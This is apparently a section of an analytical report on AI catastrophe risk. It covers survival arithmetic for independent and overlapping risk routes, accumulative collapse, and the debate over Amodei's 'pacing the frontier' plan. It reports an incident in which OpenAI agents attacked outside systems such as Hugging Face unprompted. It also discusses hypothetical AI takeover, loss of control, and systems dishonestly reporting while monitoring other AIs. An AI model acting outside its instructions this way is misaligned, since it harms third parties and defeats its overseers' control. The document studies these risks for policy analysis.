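Most of the striking examples involve very high risks. In one problem that Elga and colleagues used, the three disasters had probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent, so the chance of surviving all of them was less than 0.1 percent. When Elga posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo objected that real extinction risks are far smaller, and that for small risks the product behaves almost like a sum.

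With two risks $r_1$ and $r_2$, reducing them by $d_1$ and $d_2$ raises the chance of survival by

$$(1-r_2)\,d_1 + (1-r_1)\,d_2 + d_1 d_2$$

If neither risk exceeds 10 percent, both brackets are close to 1, and for small reductions the last term is negligible, so the gain is roughly $d_1 + d_2$. Grilo concluded that, ignoring diminishing returns, all the money should go wherever a dollar removes the most risk, almost regardless of baseline survival.

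Elga largely agreed. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, raising the first chance slightly is worth 10 percent more than raising the second by the same amount. If the first chance is 80 percent, raising it is worth about 24 percent more. He added that Ord had already noted, in Appendix D of his 2020 book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, that the effect matters little for very small risks.

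Grilo's argument works well for ranking routes but less well for estimating how much blocking one adds to the chance of survival. If each route has a risk of at most 10 percent, baseline survival can change the relative value of two equal improvements by no more than about 11 percent, however many routes there are. With five routes at 10 percent risk each, blocking one adds 6.6 percentage points instead of 10. The five separate gains add up to 32.8 points, while blocking all five adds 41. Adding up the gains is accurate only when the total risk is small.

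The same approximation appears in discussions of Ord's book. *A critique of The Precipice* compares a one in six chance of extinction from AI with a one in 100,000 chance from an asteroid, and says that eliminating the AI risk would be at least 17,000 times as valuable, a figure that comes from dividing the first probability by the second. If both are independent net probabilities, the exact ratio is 20,000, because each gain is proportional to $q_i/(1-q_i)$.

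Ord writes that when risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to each one's share of the total risk. The critique praises his mathematics of combined risks but says that he doesn't justify this rule, and that the article the rule comes from states it only as a conjecture.

One assumption that leads to Ord's rule is that raising the spending on any risk by 1 percent always cuts that risk by the same small percentage, $k$. At the best division, an extra dollar must do equal good everywhere. For small risks, a dollar on risk $i$ removes an amount proportional to $k\,r_i/v_i$, so spending has to be proportional to the risk that remains. For large risks, the survival product changes this to

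$$v_i \propto \frac{r_i}{1-r_i}$$

If the remaining risks are 1 and 5 percent, the second should get about 5.2 times as much money as the first, which is close to the ratio under Ord's rule. If they are 10 and 50 percent, the second should get nine times as much.

### When the pessimistic reading applies

How much blocking one route adds to the chance of survival depends on the chance of surviving the others. If that chance is low, blocking one route adds little because another will probably cause a catastrophe anyway, which is the discouraging lesson one might draw from cancer.

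The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gives a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe by 2100. If three equal routes make up that risk, each has a net probability of about 3.5 percent. Blocking one adds 3.2 percentage points to the chance of survival, so the other two routes take away less than a tenth of the benefit.

Suppose, as Soares believes, that misalignment has more than a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If misuse has a net probability of 20 percent, blocking it adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of survival.

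Many people are unsure which of these worlds they live in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking which interventions remain effective across a range of plausible conditions, even if nobody can estimate the final probability precisely. In the earlier example of a 1 percent chance of a pandemic, someone might think the later risk from AI is equally likely to be 1 percent or 99 percent. Preventing the pandemic adds 0.99 percentage points to the chance of survival in the first case and 0.01 in the second, an average of 0.5. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first case, so the person can plan as if the risk from AI is low, provided they count only about half the benefit they would expect if they were sure of it.

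A very high risk is also a poor reason to do nothing. With a 1 percent risk from a pandemic and a 99 percent risk from AI, blocking the AI risk raises the chance of survival from 0.99 percent to 99 percent. When several large risks remain, as with five routes at 50 percent each, blocking any one of them does little, and people have to deal with most of them to give humanity a good chance. If the danger would otherwise never end, blocking some of the routes only delays catastrophe, which helps humanity survive only if people use the extra time to end the danger.

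## AI routes that share causes or react to one another

So far this report has treated the routes to catastrophe as independent, but the same conditions may make several of them dangerous. A developer rushing to release a system may overlook both a flaw in the system's goals and a weakness that terrorists could exploit. If routes share causes, blocking one helps less than the formula for independent routes predicts.

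### Two kinds of world

Suppose there are two routes, and we are equally likely to live in a hard world or an easy one. Each route has an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a hard world and a 10 percent chance in an easy one. Within each kind of world the routes are independent, just as the two causes of death were independent among robust people and among frail people.

| | Survival in a hard world | Survival in an easy world | Average |
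|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | 4% | 81% | 42.5% |
| One route blocked | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Hard worlds turned into easy ones | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Blocking one route raises the chance of survival by 12.5 percentage points. Turning hard worlds into easy ones raises it by 38.5 points, about three times as much, even though both routes stay open.

A forecaster who knows only that each route has an average risk of 45 percent, and who assumes the routes are independent, would put the chance of survival at $0.55^2$, or about 30 percent. The forecaster would expect blocking one route to raise that chance to 55 percent, a gain of about 25 points, which is twice the true gain.

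The forecaster correctly estimates 55 percent survival with one route blocked, but starts from the wrong figure for survival with both routes open. The analyst with death records made the opposite mistake, starting from the correct survival curve but deleting a cause incorrectly. A forecaster who knew that total survival was 42.5 percent, and split the risk equally between the routes, would make the analyst's mistake too. That forecaster would estimate survival with one route blocked at $\sqrt{0.425}$, or 65 percent, a gain of about 23 points. Either way, ignoring the shared cause makes blocking one route look nearly twice as useful as it is.

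### From no overlap to complete overlap

Blocking route A saves humanity only if A would have caused a catastrophe and B would not. If $q_A$ is the net probability for A, and $q_{AB}$ is the chance that both routes would have led to catastrophe, the gain is

$$\Delta S = q_A - q_{AB}$$

The average risk of each route doesn't determine $q_{AB}$. Two routes with a 45 percent risk each can be such that both would strike in exactly the same worlds, or such that no world would have both.

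| Relation between two 45 percent routes | Chance that both would strike | Survival, both open | Survival, one blocked | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 10% | 55% | 45 |
| Each is dangerous where the other is not | 8% | 18% | 55% | 37 |
| Independent | 20.25% | 30.25% | 55% | 24.75 |
| Hard and easy worlds | 32.5% | 42.5% | 55% | 12.5 |
| Complete overlap | 45% | 55% | 55% | 0 |

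The second row also describes two equally likely kinds of world. In one, the first route has an 80 percent risk and the second has a 10 percent risk. In the other, these risks are reversed. Loss of control and misuse could be related like this. If alignment is very difficult, AI systems may escape everyone's control, including the control of people who want to misuse them. If it is easy, the systems will do what they are told, and some of the people giving the orders may want mass deaths or absolute power. Blocking one route would then raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than the independent formula predicts.

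For risks of a given size, overlap lowers the total risk because it leaves more worlds in which neither route leads to catastrophe. But it also makes blocking only one route less effective. In the example with hard and easy worlds, blocking one route adds 12.5 percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and blocking the second adds another 45.

Overlap also means that evidence of danger from one route raises the estimated risk from the other. If we learned that route A would have caused a catastrophe if nobody had blocked it, the chance that we live in a hard world would rise from 50 to 89 percent, and the risk from B would rise from 45 to 72 percent.

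### What the routes might share

Competition between developers is the most widely accepted candidate for a shared cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the competing developers, lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption among the risks of AI. He says a commercially driven race to the bottom can make them more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, attacks most of Amodei's proposals but agrees with him about this.

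Weak oversight is another shared cause. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, points out that the laws restricting government power do not account for what AI can do, such as identifying people in anonymous data or watching a whole population, and that legislatures and courts have adapted more slowly than the executive. Barak is mainly worried that a small group could seize power, but officials who don't understand AI would also struggle to check whether a developer's system is under control.

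Unsolved alignment could also affect several routes. If developers can't reliably determine how a system behaves, they can't count on it to refuse a terrorist's request or to report honestly when it monitors other AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues observe that alignment and oversight share some weaknesses. An AI system in conflict with humanity would be hard to align and also harder to control.

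These candidates differ in how far people can change them. Governments can change the rules under which companies compete, but the fundamental difficulty of alignment is fixed, and research can only find whatever solutions exist. A treaty might turn hard worlds into easy ones if competition is what makes them hard. If the reason is instead that alignment is nearly impossible, a treaty could at best keep people from building the dangerous systems. The routes would overlap to the same degree in both cases, so we could not learn from the overlap which remedy could work.

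Recent accidents provide modest evidence of shared causes. During a test in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI development, although nobody had asked them to. According to Amodei, similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The same kind of accident at several companies makes a common cause more plausible, such as similar training methods or inadequate precautions. But these incidents all involve AI systems acting outside their instructions. They suggest that failures at different companies are related, but provide little evidence about whether loss of control is related to misuse.

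Related failures matter even within one route. The earlier estimate of a 64 percent chance that at least one of twenty AI systems takes over assumed that the systems fail independently. If all twenty would fail in the same circumstances, the chance is only 5 percent, the same as for a single system, but a backup system would offer no protection.

### Damage that accumulates

A shared cause can also build up over time. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which a very powerful AI system suddenly causes a catastrophe, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms interact and gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

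Her example is set in 2035. AI-generated propaganda has made it nearly impossible to tell real events from fake ones, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the media or their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

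A rule that assigns each catastrophe to its trigger would record this one as a cyberattack. Preventing the attack might achieve little, because a society in that condition could collapse after a pandemic or a financial crisis instead. Suppose three kinds of shock each occur at a rate of 2 percent a year, and half of all shocks destroy the weakened society. Its chance of lasting 30 years is $e^{-0.9}$, or 41 percent. Preventing one kind of shock raises that chance to 55 percent. Making society robust enough that only one shock in ten destroys it raises the chance to 84 percent without preventing any shocks.

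Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence for a collapse without recovery, since the world's economies and governments survived it. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations to test the idea further.

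Accumulating damage may also give little warning. Vredenburgh, replying to Cappelen and colleagues, compares it to a financial crisis. Banks reduced their cash reserves over several decades. During that time, a bank in difficulty could still borrow from others, so there were few failures to prompt stricter rules. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and she thinks societies need similar ways to measure their vulnerability to AI.

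She also argues that accumulating risk undermines the four layers of safety, any one of which was supposed to be enough. For example, a technical plateau would prevent a takeover by a future superintelligence, but people could still spread existing AI systems through banks, armies and governments until those institutions became fragile.

### When blocking one route changes another

In the two-world example, blocking one route doesn't change how dangerous the other is. Real measures can change it, just as a cure for one disease can leave patients weaker against another. This problem is different from a shared cause, and it can arise even between routes that were initially independent.

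Barak's main example is restricting access to the most capable AI systems. This should make misuse harder, since fewer people could use them to plan an attack. But it would also give those who keep access an advantage over everyone else. Barak argues that the press, ordinary citizens and the bodies that oversee governments need strong AI to hold the powerful to account.

Some invented figures show how much such a side effect can matter. The three risks are net probabilities and independent of one another.

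| Measure | Loss of control | Misuse | Concentration of power | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 10% | 57.6% |
| Restrict access, no side effect | 20% | 10% | 10% | 64.8% |
| Restrict access, with side effect | 20% | 10% | 15% | 61.2% |
| Cut all three risks by a quarter | 15% | 15% | 7.5% | 66.8% |

Halving the risk of misuse would add 7.2 percentage points to the chance of survival if nothing else changed. If it also raised the concentrated-power risk from 10 to 15 percent, half of that gain would disappear, and a rise to 20 percent would erase all of it. Cutting every risk by a quarter would improve the chance of survival more than halving misuse would, even if halving misuse had no side effect.

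Barak thinks better technical safety is one such broader measure. It would reduce the danger of losing control, make AI trustworthy enough to help oversee governments, and make society more stable by preventing smaller accidents. He doesn't think it is enough, and also wants stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and laws that stop governments from using AI to seize power.

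The size of the side effect from restricting access is a matter of judgement. Barak offers arguments but no measurements, and he works at OpenAI, which sells access to its systems, though he writes in a personal capacity. He expects AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers, so keeping it from defenders could increase the danger from cyberattacks. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees restrictions as a way to gain time to develop better defences.

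A side effect can involve several steps. In one of Barak's scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and restricts all new models, so the best systems are used only for national security and inside the companies that make them. China responds with a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first while it has an advantage. The restriction, meant to prevent misuse, has increased the danger of war.

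Preventing an accident can make a later catastrophe more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest using accidents and near-accidents that occur anyway to win support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since an accident does harm and may not lead to a ban. Vredenburgh objects to the harsher strategy of loosening safety rules in the hope of a useful accident, because the regulator would be using the victims merely as a means.

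Reactions can also be helpful, as when people freed from malaria have more reason to protect themselves against other diseases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a similar reaction between companies. When recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and he says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but if he is right, a company that makes its own systems safer also reduces the danger from its competitors' systems.

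### Is slowing development like slowing ageing?

Slowing ageing would lower the hazard from many diseases at once, and slowing AI development looks like the natural counterpart. More capable systems could raise the hazards from loss of control, misuse and concentrated power, so slower progress should lower all three at any given date.

But survival also depends on how long the danger lasts. Slower aging gives a person extra years of life, whereas slower AI development could lengthen the dangerous period that humanity has to get through. If that period lasts five years at a total hazard rate of 10 percent a year, the chance of survival is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61 percent. At the same rate over seven and a half years, the chance falls to 47 percent. A slowdown that lengthened the period this much would have to cut the yearly hazard by more than a third to improve the chance of survival. Cutting the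 hazard in half would raise the chance to 69 percent, even over the longer period.

But if the danger comes mainly from each new generation of systems rather than from each year of using them, a longer gap between generations does not add risk. Any precautions people take during the gap then lower the overall risk.

Amodei recognises that the value of a slowdown depends on how people use the time. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that period. He thinks they can learn much more from current models, and that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Such a delay is the favourable case because it adds time before the most dangerous period begins.

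Two developments changed Amodei's mind in 2026. One was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which he feared could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other was the attack by OpenAI's agents. No one was hurt, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

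His plan, "pacing the frontier", has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. By November he was also proposing legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

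Amodei assumes that several dangers grow because capabilities are advancing faster than precautions. This assumption is most convincing for loss of control. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists uses for the extra time, most of which concern alignment, testing and understanding what happens inside AI models. For society's slower problems, Amodei mentions more time for public debate. Barak doubts that people would use that time well. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but have been slow to act on climate change, and he suspects that the risks of AI may be more like climate change.

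### What the critics of pacing assume

Some critics reject the idea that competition makes AI more dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. He cites Meta's decision to delay its AI agent over safety concerns. If he is right, an industry-wide slowdown would address a cause that doesn't exist. One company's delay is limited evidence, though, because a company may be willing to wait a few weeks but not to fall a year behind.

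Others see the danger in particular companies. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train AI, says companies should slow down if they believe their systems are becoming uncontrollable. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI much the same. Slowing down would be enough if the cause were how those two companies work, but if the cause is the race itself, a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

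Trump calls the fear of an AI takeover a hoax and objects that slowing American companies would help China. On this view the two routes have little in common, and a slowdown would increase the risk of Chinese dominance without reducing any real risk of takeover. Amodei also takes the danger of Chinese dominance seriously, but he thinks restricting exports of advanced chips could preserve America's lead during a slowdown.

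Jack Dorsey, who used to run Twitter, supports independent evaluation but opposes restrictions that would concentrate power by giving the leading companies control over frontier AI. Barak adds that a pause could keep competitors from catching up, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. A pause might even intensify the race if companies stopped training new models but fought harder to sell their existing ones.

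Karpf accepts that the commercial race is a cause of the danger but doubts that the companies in it can remove that cause. He writes that supervisors inside banks are effective because governments require them, whereas evaluators working at Anthropic for much less than the people around them would soon apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited before both collapsed. Karpf therefore sees weak public oversight as the cause to address first. Amodei is closer to this view than Karpf's essay suggests, since Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at other companies.

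David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, rejects pacing because it does too little. He told The Indian Express that regulation is not enough and called for an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI. His position makes sense if the shared cause is the existence of extremely powerful AI, because developing the same systems more slowly would only postpone the danger.

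Elon Musk supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, which is a weaker version of pacing. This might reduce misuse, but it would leave the most powerful systems running inside the companies, where Barak fears failures are more likely to go unnoticed.

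### Why a shared cause can be harder to change

Each company can improve the safeguards on its own model, but ending a race requires companies to act together. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees he was open to slowing development but worried that competitors would not coordinate. Agreement between countries is harder still. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a passage in which the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

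Vredenburgh points out that each new AI system may add very little risk while offering clear benefits, so a cautious official could reasonably approve every one. Only someone who considered all the decisions together would see a reason to stop. Officials who judge AI systems one at a time could therefore let a shared cause grow without approving anything that looked dangerous.

A measure against a shared cause can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. In the two-world example, turning hard worlds into easy ones adds 38.5 percentage points to the chance of survival, while blocking one route adds 12.5. A measure with a one in three chance of turning hard worlds into easy ones therefore adds about 12.8 points on average, slightly more than blocking one route for certain.

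That comparison assumes that ending the race removes the whole difference between hard and easy worlds. If ending it lowered the risk from each route in a hard world only from 80 to 60 percent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise by 6 points, about half as much as from blocking one route. To match blocking one route, ending the race would have to lower both risks to about 46 percent. The case for acting on competition depends on how much of the danger competition causes, and nobody has measured that.
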